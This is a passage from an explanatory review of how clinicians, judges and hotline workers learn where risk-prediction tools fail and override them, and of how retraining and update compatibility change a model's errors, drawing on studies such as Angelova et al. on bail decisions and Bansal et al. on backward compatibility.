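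The scores may be accurate in both cases, and the judge could still reasonably reject the recommendations, because the scores cover only the chance of a missed court date or rearrest. The judge might accept that the man with the gun was unlikely to be arrested again, but worry about how much harm he would do if he reoffended. The 62-year-old might well be arrested again, but for something the judge considers too minor to justify detention.

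### What users know about a tool's data

Users can make several of these complaints only if they know what data a tool uses, and many don't. Some clinicians thought TREWS only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the old alert did, when it combines many measurements with the patient's history. Henry and colleagues found that this misunderstanding did not stop people from using it.

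Not knowing a tool's inputs can still make its failures harder to predict. One nurse wasn't sure whether CONCERN used vital signs or laboratory values. It uses how often nurses record vital signs and write notes, the content of those notes, the medication given, and comments on the vital signs. Someone who thinks it uses laboratory results has no reason to expect failures when charting is late.

Users who know a tool's inputs can also change them to influence its output. Some nurses said they had changed their charting, or would change it, to make CONCERN's prediction match their own view of the patient. The developers trained the model on notes from nurses who were not trying to influence it, so its performance could drift if enough nurses do this.

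The tools in courts are often simpler, but judges misunderstand them too. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study objected to a defendant's "new criminal activity" score because the defendant faced only one charge. The score predicts arrests after release and doesn't describe the current charge. In Pennsylvania, all but two of the judges had some misconception about the sentencing tool. It prints "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else, but some judges believed that it showed them risk scores.

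After each decision, Yacoby and colleagues gave the judge a counterfactual explanation to show how the recommendation depended on the data. These explanations list single changes to a defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. For instance, one might show that a defendant with one missed court date instead of two would have received a less restrictive recommendation. A judge could use this to identify recommendations that depend on a single fact and consider how much that fact should matter.

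At first, the judges thought the changes in the lists were real, and one asked whether the defendant now had only one missed court date. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them because they had to decide about the actual defendant. The last four judges received more training, and nearly all could explain what the lists meant, but they did the same when deciding cases. Only one of the eight judges described a use for the lists, saying that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change would raise doubts about the tool.

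The researchers suspect that legal training explains this. Judges learn to ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not how a formula would have treated a different defendant. It may be easier to teach judges about a tool when they are not deciding a case. Henry and colleagues make a similar suggestion about clinicians, who had little time to explore TREWS's more advanced features while treating patients.

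### Which outcomes users hear about

Clinicians seem to know what feedback they are missing. Several Sepsis Watch physicians asked to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the system had detected. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some said they would need to have dismissed an alert and then seen the patient diagnosed with sepsis. But a clinician may never hear of such a case if the patient is diagnosed after moving to another ward.

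People in different parts of a hospital also see different outcomes. One Sepsis Watch nurse was impressed by how many patients arrived in her cardiac intensive care unit after the system had flagged them. She would not have seen the flagged patients who recovered quickly and went home. The emergency physician remembered the opposite, patients who went to intensive care without a call. Both could be right about what they saw and still misjudge the system's accuracy.

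Judges often hear about the outcomes they worry about through the news. One judge told Esthappan that the worst nightmare was releasing someone who then hurt another person. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against decisions that might appear in it the next day. Esthappan found no similar public scrutiny of judges who detained low-risk defendants unnecessarily. News coverage makes selective feedback worse because, even among released defendants, judges are more likely to hear about the few who commit serious crimes than the many who return to court.

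### Learning from colleagues

Users can also adopt a colleague's beliefs without testing them. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study never looked at the Public Safety Assessment when deciding cases in court and said that colleagues spent little time on it either, because its recommendations sometimes seemed far off. The judge also called it "totally not valid" for domestic violence cases. This account doesn't show how many of the judges had formed that opinion from their own cases.

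Users could estimate the error rate much more precisely by pooling their experience. In the earlier worked example, one user's 20 subgroup cases were consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%. If ten colleagues each had 20 different cases, with four errors each, they could combine them to narrow that range to about 15% to 26%.

But people don't tell their colleagues about every case. Suppose the ten mention all 40 errors but only 16 of the 160 successes. A newcomer who hears these stories may conclude that the tool is wrong 71% of the time. Stories can also make a tool sound better than it is, because an alert that came to nothing is less memorable than a deteriorating patient caught early. A physician in Schwartz and colleagues' study said that accounts of colleagues catching such a patient early would "pull like a lot of weight."

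A tool's bad reputation can also keep people from collecting evidence that the reputation is wrong. A new judge who hears that a tool is useless has little reason to look at it, and so can fall into the trap Denrell and March describe without having had a bad experience with the tool. Stories about an old version may also keep circulating after an update.

Sepsis Watch makes relying on other people's knowledge part of the job. A small group of nurses sees far more of the system's predictions than any one physician, so the nurses have a better chance of learning when it fails. The physicians mostly learn about the nurses and the system together. When a patient with sepsis arrives in intensive care and no nurse has phoned, the physician can't easily tell whether the system gave a low score or the nurse decided to wait. Physicians sometimes asked the nurses why a patient's score was high, but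 the nurses couldn't tell them because the system doesn't show the reasons for its scores.

### Whether the named failures are real

None of these studies systematically compared the failures that users named with a record of the tool's errors. The table lists some of the more specific claims and any other evidence for them.

| Claim | Study | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are out of date when charting is late | Schwartz and colleagues | Likely, because the system works from charting, but nobody measured how often it happens |
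| Blood cultures have too much influence on alerts | Sandhu and colleagues | Calls followed orders by about an hour, but signs of infection could have prompted both |
| Old criminal records make scores too high | Esthappan | The tools do count past records, but only outcomes could show whether they count them too heavily |
| The tool is not valid for domestic violence cases | Yacoby and colleagues | None beyond the judge's impression |
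| The high-risk category is less accurate than the low-risk one | Pruss | An outside audit found this |
| The tool is biased in favor of sex offenders | Pruss | Pruss reports that this is false |

People may also misreport how they use a tool. Yacoby and colleagues point out that people are bad at describing their own reasoning, and that judges may play down a tool's influence to protect their sense of expertise. Several of the judges who said they focused on the details of the case also described deferring to the tool's recommendation. The clinicians whom Schwartz and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, may have held back criticism because they knew that the interviewer worked with the CONCERN team.

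The people who agree to an interview may be unusual too. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, and some who declined said they didn't know enough about the tool, so judges in general may know even less about it than her interviews suggest. The interviews discussed here all took place before August 2023 and concerned alerts and risk scores. Clinicians who use language models may form their expectations differently, since they can ask a follow-up question when an answer seems wrong.

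The two claims about Pennsylvania's tool show that a user's confidence or interest is a poor guide to whether a belief is true. The judge who wrongly thought the tool favored sex offenders otherwise advocated risk assessment. Another judge correctly doubted the high-risk category, but was citing the audit rather than personal experience. Even that correct belief would be hard to apply in court, because the form prints the same two words for high-risk and low-risk defendants.

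## Records of overrides in deployed systems

Interviews show where clinicians and judges think a tool fails, but not whether they override it in the right cases. Records of real decisions can show this, but in courts researchers first have to account for selective feedback, where outcomes are observed only for some decisions.

### Bail decisions in one American city

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's risk tool is a points scale that rates each defendant from one to six on two risks, missing court and a new arrest. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is six, which happened in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins.

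Judges could override the tool for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Its recommendations still influenced them, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

A judge who prefers to release more people will override many detention recommendations, even if the judge's ranking of defendants by risk matches the tool's. The gap between 12% and 54% therefore doesn't show that judges were better at catching the tool's harsh mistakes than its lenient ones.

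### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed to separate leniency from disagreement about risk. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or get arrested, which the researchers call misconduct. They compare this with releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of those 80 would have committed misconduct, the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate from about 14% to 16%. A judge who overrode the tool only out of leniency or strictness would match the tool's misconduct rate.

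The judge will have detained some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers fill this gap by comparing judges. The court assigns cases almost at random, depending on who is on shift, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release just over 70% of them and others more than 95%, so few outcomes are missing for the most lenient judges. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fit a line through the points, and extend it to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone. They repeat this for defendants below each of a series of score cutoffs.

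On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's at the same release rate. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

The comparison with random release depends heavily on where the fitted line ends. The line puts misconduct at 14.7% if judges released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the 83% of defendants they actually released. These figures imply a misconduct rate of about 9% for the defendants in jail, which would mean judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, the rate for detained defendants would be about 20%, and judges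 would have been detaining the riskier people. This rough calculation ignores the researchers' adjustments for shift and time. The estimate of 69% is very uncertain in any case, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 97%.

The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more secure. It held when the researchers fitted the lines in other ways, and when they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered every possible outcome for the remaining defendants. This second check put the share of judges who did worse at 87% or more. Without random assignment, the researchers could say only that the share was between 0% and 98%.

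Some of the 62 judges would beat the tool by luck, so the researchers also checked whether judges' performance lasted. Each percentage point by which a judge was predicted to trail the tool, based on early cases, corresponded to a gap of about 0.7 points in later cases. This suggests lasting differences between judges, although the estimates are too noisy to identify exactly which judges belong to the 10%.

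### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues studied these differences by putting judges with at least a 90% chance of being worse than the tool in one group and all other judges in another. The second group can include judges who were probably somewhat worse than the tool, but the group did better on average.

Judges whose overrides helped and judges whose overrides did harm overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. A court administrator who counted overrides would therefore see no difference between the two groups.

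Years of experience didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. If judges learned where the tool fails just by doing the job, we might expect those who had served longer to do better. But years as a judge are not the same as years using this tool. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so one of them could easily have reached statistical significance by chance.

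How judges use information that the tool lacks seems to matter more. Judges in this court usually decide from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges saw. The report includes facts that don't affect the score, such as the defendant's address, details of the charges, and warnings from pretrial staff about a threat to a victim or signs of mental illness.

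The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the scored facts alone. If judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly above the tool's. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than the predicted ones and the weaker judges' led to more, so whatever judges added to the scored facts helped the first group and hurt the second.

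For example, the weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were more willing to release people about whom pretrial staff had raised a warning, even though those warnings did predict misconduct. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the tool's, and their predictable use of everything the researchers coded from the reports, including these details, explains only about one point of that. The rest may come mostly from inconsistent decisions about similar defendants. The same analysis explains hardly any of the better judges' advantage, so it is still unclear what they noticed.

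Some of that advantage may come from the conditions judges set on release rather than from better prediction. The better judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If these conditions prevent misconduct, judges who impose them more often will see less misconduct even if they are no better at choosing whom to release. Setting effective conditions is a useful skill, but it is different from knowing when a score is wrong.

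The weaker judges were also the ones who became harsher after hearing about another defendant's violent arrest, as described earlier. Their release rates fell by an average of 5.6 points over the four shifts after they first heard such a case, while the better judges' rates barely changed. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study, includes a graph showing that the weaker judges' release rates fell by about 12 points in the second shift. The difference between the groups is about 6 points, but this estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of roughly 3.

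The judge who heard the case had usually not released that defendant, so the arrest was not feedback on the judge's own decision. Among all judges, release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift. A judge who had learned something about the tool's errors would presumably have remembered it for longer.

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who committed misconduct, including the facts about them that the tool doesn't use. This would probably help judges learn which facts indicate a higher risk of misconduct. To learn which facts don't, they would also need to hear about the defendants who returned to court without incident.

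### Whether judges had other aims

This analysis counts judges as less accurate if more of the people they release commit misconduct. That is fair only if judges are trying to prevent misconduct. The law allows bail judges in this city to consider only misconduct, but they could still care more about some crimes or defendants than others.

The researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. But they used the lowest available cost for each broad type of crime, so a murder counted the same as an assault. We can't tell from this measure whether judges were trying to prevent the rare, very serious crimes that the judges in Esthappan's interviews feared most.

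Angelova and colleagues also grouped cases by the defendant's race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool. More accurate judges tended to have smaller racial disparities in release, so a concern for racial fairness is unlikely to explain the weaker judges' results. But these checks could miss an aim that affects decisions in every group, such as keeping the parents of young children out of jail.

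### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges at sentencing may legitimately have aims other than preventing crime, such as punishing in proportion to blame, so it is harder to tell which of their overrides are mistakes.

In 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who would normally go to jail or prison. If a defendant scores below a cutoff, the judge sees a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment, such as probation. The state originally set the cutoff to select the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk.

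*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases and gave alternative punishments to 16% of the defendants who scored above the cutoff for them. The recommendation still influenced judges. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

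The overrides tended to favor young defendants. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison. Youth raises the score substantially. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult adds only 9.

These judges may have been right about risk. Courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy, so a judge might accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong punishment. If researchers graded overrides only by whether people reoffended, many of these decisions would look like errors. In the published 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' departures from the tool as "suggestive of alternative objectives."

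They also tested whether judges overrode the tool because they knew more about a defendant's risk. They built a second estimate of risk from sentencing records, but it did not predict which defendants with the same score would get an override. This estimate could use only recorded facts, so the test could not detect whether a judge had learned something relevant from testimony or from the defendant's family.

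Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. Overall incarceration of the defendants it covered didn't change either, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, which covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia and found that people with low scores spent markedly less time in jail. This is compatible with no change in overall incarceration, since other defendants can spend more time in jail.

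Judges appeared to use the tool less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges didn't find it useful. They may have learned from experience that it added little. But judges rarely find out how a different sentence would have turned out, so they may instead have gone back to old habits as the tool became less novel.

### When agreement hides an override

Court records also don't always show who overrode the tool. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defense had already agreed on. The judge must approve the sentence, but the prosecutor may have been the one who disregarded the score.

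Other overrides happen before the judge sees anything. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia, which uses a separate tool at that stage. Pretrial officers there may formally override the tool's recommendation if they give the court a written reason. But many pretrial workers acknowledged influencing the scores or recommendations in other ways, some of which leave no digital trace. The manual also leaves room for interpretation. For example, it counts people as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he didn't care whether they had tax paperwork as proof.

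If an officer adjusts a defendant's score and the judge then follows the recommendation, the records will show the judge agreeing with the tool, even though the officer has already overridden it. An analysis of such records would underestimate how often people disagree with the tool and might attribute the officer's knowledge or mistakes to it.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it makes a decision have fewer downsides for them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the downsides of certain decisions for judges, which could happen even if their beliefs about the defendant stay the same.

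Several judges similarly told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score if the person later reoffended. This may explain why sentences for rape fell by about 24% after Virginia introduced a second tool, for sex offenders, even though that tool could only recommend longer sentences, for people with high scores. A judge can use a score for this kind of protection without having any opinion about when the score is right.

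### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Researchers can't ethically show wrong risk scores to people making real decisions about children or defendants. But a software fault once caused staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to see wrong scores. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate a family, which is a different decision from a court's choice of whether to jail someone.

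From August 2016, hotline workers who took calls about possible abuse or neglect also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which summarized county records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the system labeled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

The tool changed which calls the workers investigated, although they investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived. They investigated 71% of the calls that met the standard for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% before the tool.

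For part of this period, faulty database queries entered zeros for some facts about families, so the scores workers saw were sometimes wrong. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done through the end of 2017.

Workers were good at recognizing serious cases even when the scores were too low. When the system showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

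They were worse at resisting scores that were too high, and responded clearly to these only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all calls that the system labeled mandatory, and 57% of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. Having to get a supervisor's approval probably discouraged some overrides, and some of the families mislabeled this way may have deserved an investigation for reasons the score didn't reflect.

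De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study from Maryland, where human errors had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offenses. This suggests that professions may differ in which kind of error they are better at catching.

The "correct" score in the hotline study is only a prediction, and workers may have been right to disagree with it. Outcomes of the investigations give the score some independent support. Among investigated calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low and in only 15% of the others. However, nobody knows what investigations would have found in the families that workers screened out.

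These results show that people can reject wrong advice in real, high-stakes work, but not that the workers knew where the tool was failing. Workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained facts that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. Someone who read those records could recognize a dangerous situation without suspecting a problem with the score.

Scores were too low when important parts of a family's history were missing, a pattern the workers could have learned. They apparently corrected many individual errors without discovering this fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have discovered it if the system had displayed the facts behind each score.

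This protection may weaken as new workers join. These workers had learned to read case records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start with a score on the screen will learn to read them too. The protection also depends on workers having the time and access to look at the records.

### What hospital alert records can show

Hospital software can log whether a clinician accepted or dismissed each alert, but these logs are weak evidence of how well clinicians understand a system. Suppose a clinician receives 100 sepsis alerts, 38 of them correct (the same share as for TREWS), and accepts 38. The clinician may have accepted exactly the correct ones, but someone who accepted 38 at random would accept alerts for about 14 of the patients with sepsis and dismiss the alerts for the other 24.

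Another clinician might accept all 100 and still understand the system well. With the treatment payoffs used earlier, the break-even point is 20%, so a clinician who couldn't tell the alerts apart should act on every one.

Changes in acceptance over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 40 of every 100 alerts are right, and a nurse accepts 60 alerts in the first month and 45 in the sixth. The table shows two ways this drop could happen.

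| | Right alerts accepted (of 40) | Wrong alerts accepted (of 60) | All alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Sixth month, if the nurse has learned to spot false alarms | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Sixth month, if the nurse is tired of alerts | 24 | 21 | 45 |

The overall acceptance rate is the same in both cases. In the first, the nurse has stopped acting on many false alarms and misses no more patients than before. In the second, the nurse pays less attention to every alert and misses eight more patients who need help.

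Acceptance can also fall because the system has changed. Suppose a silent update reduces the number of right alerts from 40 in every 100 to 10, and the nurse still judges right and wrong alerts as well as in the first month. The nurse will then accept 8 of the 10 right alerts and 42 of the 90 wrong ones, or 50 of the 100. A manager who saw acceptance drop from 60% to 50% might blame the nurse for a change caused by the update.

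Researchers have asked whether doctors are justified in overriding treatment guidelines, rather than AI advice. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The study found that measurable differences in how much patients benefit from treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. However, Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, which may be because physicians know when the guidelines don't apply.

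Similar evidence on sepsis, deterioration and imaging alerts would be very useful. A hospital would need to find out what happened to patients after both accepted and dismissed alerts, then compare how often clinicians accepted correct alerts with how often they accepted wrong ones. Because treatment can prevent the outcome an alert predicted, experts might have to review a random sample of cases to decide which alerts were correct. The hospital could repeat the comparison each month, with the same clinicians and the same version of the system, to see whether clinicians learn.

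Even this would not test a clinician's mental model alone, because a nurse who examines every patient carefully could reject nearly all the false alarms without knowing when the system fails, much as the hotline workers rejected wrong scores. Nurses' actions before they reach the bedside may reveal more. A nurse who goes sooner to the kinds of patients for whom alerts are usually right than to the kinds for whom they are usually wrong has probably learned something about the system. Hospitals could look for this pattern by recording the time between each alert and the first check on the patient, as long as they also accounted for how ill the patients already seemed.

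## Simulations of how retraining changes a model's errors

A hospital or court normally runs one version of a tool at a time, so its records don't show what another version would have advised in the same case. Researchers can find out by training an old and a new version of a model on past data and running both on the same cases.

### What makes an update compatible

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrow the idea of compatibility from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. They call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. A globally compatible update is right in every case the old version got right, so it is compatible with any user's mental model.

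Few updates meet the global standard in full, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes with the compatibility score:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

An update scores 1 if it makes no new errors, and 0 only if it is wrong in every case the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all of the new version's errors are new, but an accurate update whose errors are all new can score close to 1, as the readmission example shows.

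### The readmission example per 1,000 patients

In that example, the old version makes 50 errors per 1,000 patients and the new version makes 20. All 20 are among elderly patients, where the doctor has stopped second-guessing the system. Suppose that she used to catch a share *c* of the old errors, and that she is right whenever she overrides the system. Before the update, she made 50(1 − *c*) wrong decisions. Afterwards she makes 20, because she accepts all the wrong advice about elderly patients. The update makes her decisions worse overall only when

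20 > 50(1 − *c*)

which means that she must have been catching more than 60% of the old errors.

| Share of old errors the doctor caught | Wrong decisions before the update | Wrong decisions after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 20 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 20 |

An update like this does the most harm where users had learned the old errors well. Users who had learned little about those errors lose little useful knowledge and benefit from the higher accuracy. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, readers avoided at most 23% of the system's errors. If the doctor caught errors at that rate, the update would cut her wrong decisions from about 39 to 20. But those readers were new to their system, and a doctor who had used one for a year might catch more errors.

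The harm may also be temporary. A doctor who used to catch 80% of the old errors would be back to ten wrong decisions once she caught half of the new ones. Learning to do that could take a long time, because at 20 patients a week she would come across a new error only about once every two and a half weeks.

The compatibility score for this update is 930/950, or 97.9%, which is the lowest score possible for an update that raises accuracy from 95% to 98%. If *p* is the old version's accuracy and *q* is the new version's, the score can't be lower than (*p* + *q* − 1)/*p*. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the score would equal the new version's accuracy, 98% here. A compatibility score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate both versions are.

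### Retraining on more data

To see how compatible ordinary retraining is, Bansal and colleagues simulated updates to models that predict whether a convicted person will reoffend, a patient will die in hospital, or a borrower will default on a loan. They trained each old version on 200 cases and each new version on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a case, and a simple neural network.

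They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Prediction | Old AUROC | New AUROC | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
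| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital death | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital death | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The new version ranked people better in all six comparisons, but it was wrong in 24% to 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

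The score of 0.40 is hard to reconcile with a useful hospital model. Suppose the old version is right in a share *p* of cases. The new version is right in 40% of those cases and at most all of the others, so its accuracy is at most 1 − 0.6*p*. For one pair of models, the new version can match the old one's accuracy only if *p* is 62.5% or less. Averaging over many runs raises this limit, but only to 70%.

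*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a later paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, reports that 13% of the patients in its version of this dataset died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 87% of the time. Unless the 2019 simulation used a very different mix of patients, either the old versions were much less than 87% accurate, or the new versions lost accuracy at the cutoff for predicting death even though they ranked patients better. In either case, a hospital would have little reason to use such a pair of models.

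Increasing the training data from 200 cases to 5,000 probably also makes retraining look more disruptive than it usually is. A model trained on 200 cases gets many cases right by luck, and a better model won't necessarily get those same cases right. The simulations show that retraining can bring many new errors while improving a model's overall performance, but the scores are poor estimates of what a routine update would do.

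### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary retraining ignores the old version's predictions. It adjusts the new model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = *L* + *λ* × (*L* on cases the old version got right)

Here *L* is the ordinary loss and *λ* is a weight that the developer chooses. With *λ* = 1, every case the old version got right counts twice. For example, if the new model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, the ordinary loss is 2.3 (−ln 0.1). With the penalty, the loss is 4.6 if the old version was right and still 2.3 if it was wrong. Training therefore pushes the remaining errors towards cases that the old version also got wrong, where users may already expect them.

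Bansal and colleagues retrained the models with different weights and plotted performance against compatibility. At first, compatibility rose with little loss of performance. Beyond roughly the middle of the curves, further gains in compatibility reduced performance more, so a developer could not make an update fully compatible without a larger loss.

They also tried making the new version copy the old version's probabilities, either in every case or only in those the old version got right. Both methods did worse than the simple penalty. The old version was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable. Copying it in every case also reproduces its mistakes.

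The right weight depends on how easily users can learn the system's errors and how much harm new errors would do. The readmission arithmetic suggests that it also depends on how many old errors users were catching. If they caught few, a developer who gives up accuracy for compatibility gains little, because users have little knowledge of the system's errors to preserve.

Another option is to retrain the users. Bansal and colleagues warn that this may be impractical if updates are frequent, and that developers often can't summarize the differences between two versions in a form people can understand. Developers can also combine user retraining with more compatible updates, which leave users with less to relearn.

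### Models that rank patients

The compatibility score requires each prediction to be either right or wrong, but many hospital tools only rank patients by risk, so scoring them requires a cutoff. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, show that the choice of cutoff can determine the score. In one of their examples, both versions rank every patient perfectly, yet the score is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 depending on the new version's cutoff.

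Their alternative considers pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. It takes the pairs that the old version ordered correctly and measures the share that the new version also orders correctly. The lowest possible score follows the same formula as before, with AUROC in place of accuracy. If both versions have an AUROC of 0.8, the score is at least 0.75.

Ötles and colleagues tested this on the same kind of hospital-death prediction, training the old version on data from 1,000 patients and the new version on data from 5,000. Over 40 repetitions, ordinary retraining reversed an average of 5.3% of the pairs that the old version had ordered correctly (a score of 0.947). Adding a penalty for these reversals reduced the average to 3.4% (a score of 0.966). To make the comparison hard for their method, they used the best of 150 candidate models from ordinary retraining in each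 repetition.

AUROC fell by 0.009 with the penalty. The drop was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 0.030, which could outweigh the benefit of the extra compatibility. Ötles and colleagues did not test with users, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good score on their measure.

### Who bears the new errors

Siddappa and colleagues cite a study by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues in which retraining a clinical model on the same data changed predictions for individual patients without changing the AUROC. They also cite Bilionis's *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (2026) for the finding that repeated retraining changes predictions more for some sociodemographic groups than for others. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) uses the changes caused by randomness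 in training as a baseline before examining the effects of noisy updates.

Siddappa and colleagues also used ordinary retraining as their baseline, to isolate the effect of adding laboratory results to an emergency department's model. They used data from 78,475 visits to one hospital and predicted, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital would admit. They trained one new version on the old inputs and another on the old inputs plus laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then.

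The version with laboratory results was better overall. When each version flagged the riskiest 20% of visits, the version with laboratory results flagged 38.4% of the patients who were later admitted, and the other flagged 35.9%. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results, it flagged only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the other version. A typical test set had 889 of these patients, so it flagged about 38 of them instead of 167. At a second hospital, the percentages for this group were 4.9% and 22.6%.

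Much of this happened because the model had correctly learned that patients without test results are usually less ill. The new version predicted that 26.7% of these patients would be admitted, which was closer to the actual 22.7% than the other version's prediction of 33.9%. But it was no better at identifying the sick patients among them, so it ranked nearly all the untested patients below tested ones.

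This kind of failure would be hard for a nurse to discover, because the patients who drop off the list are the ones the hospital knows least about, and the system gives no advice about them. A nurse who had learned to rely on the old list to pick out untested patients who needed attention would now be wrong to do so.

A penalty for reversing correctly ordered pairs solved only part of the problem. It raised the share of admitted patients without laboratory results who made the list from 4.2% to 11.3%. But with the penalty, the update corrected only about 6% of the old version's mistakes in ordering untested patients relative to each other, instead of 14%. Another method kept the old model unchanged and added a separate adjustment for laboratory results. This preserved the order of the untested patients exactly, but only 7.3% of those later admitted made the list, because tested patients still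 moved above them.

The best remedy changed the alert list without changing the model. Siddappa and colleagues gave untested patients the share of the list they would have had after ordinary retraining. Among untested patients who were later admitted, the share flagged returned to 18.7%, while the figure for all admitted patients fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. The remedy worked less well for untested Black patients, flagging 11.7% of those later admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

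### Updates to language models

Language model researchers call a new error a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures how often the new version gets a question wrong when the old version got it right. This rate is one minus the compatibility score. In one example, the older version of Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer version chose the howler monkey.

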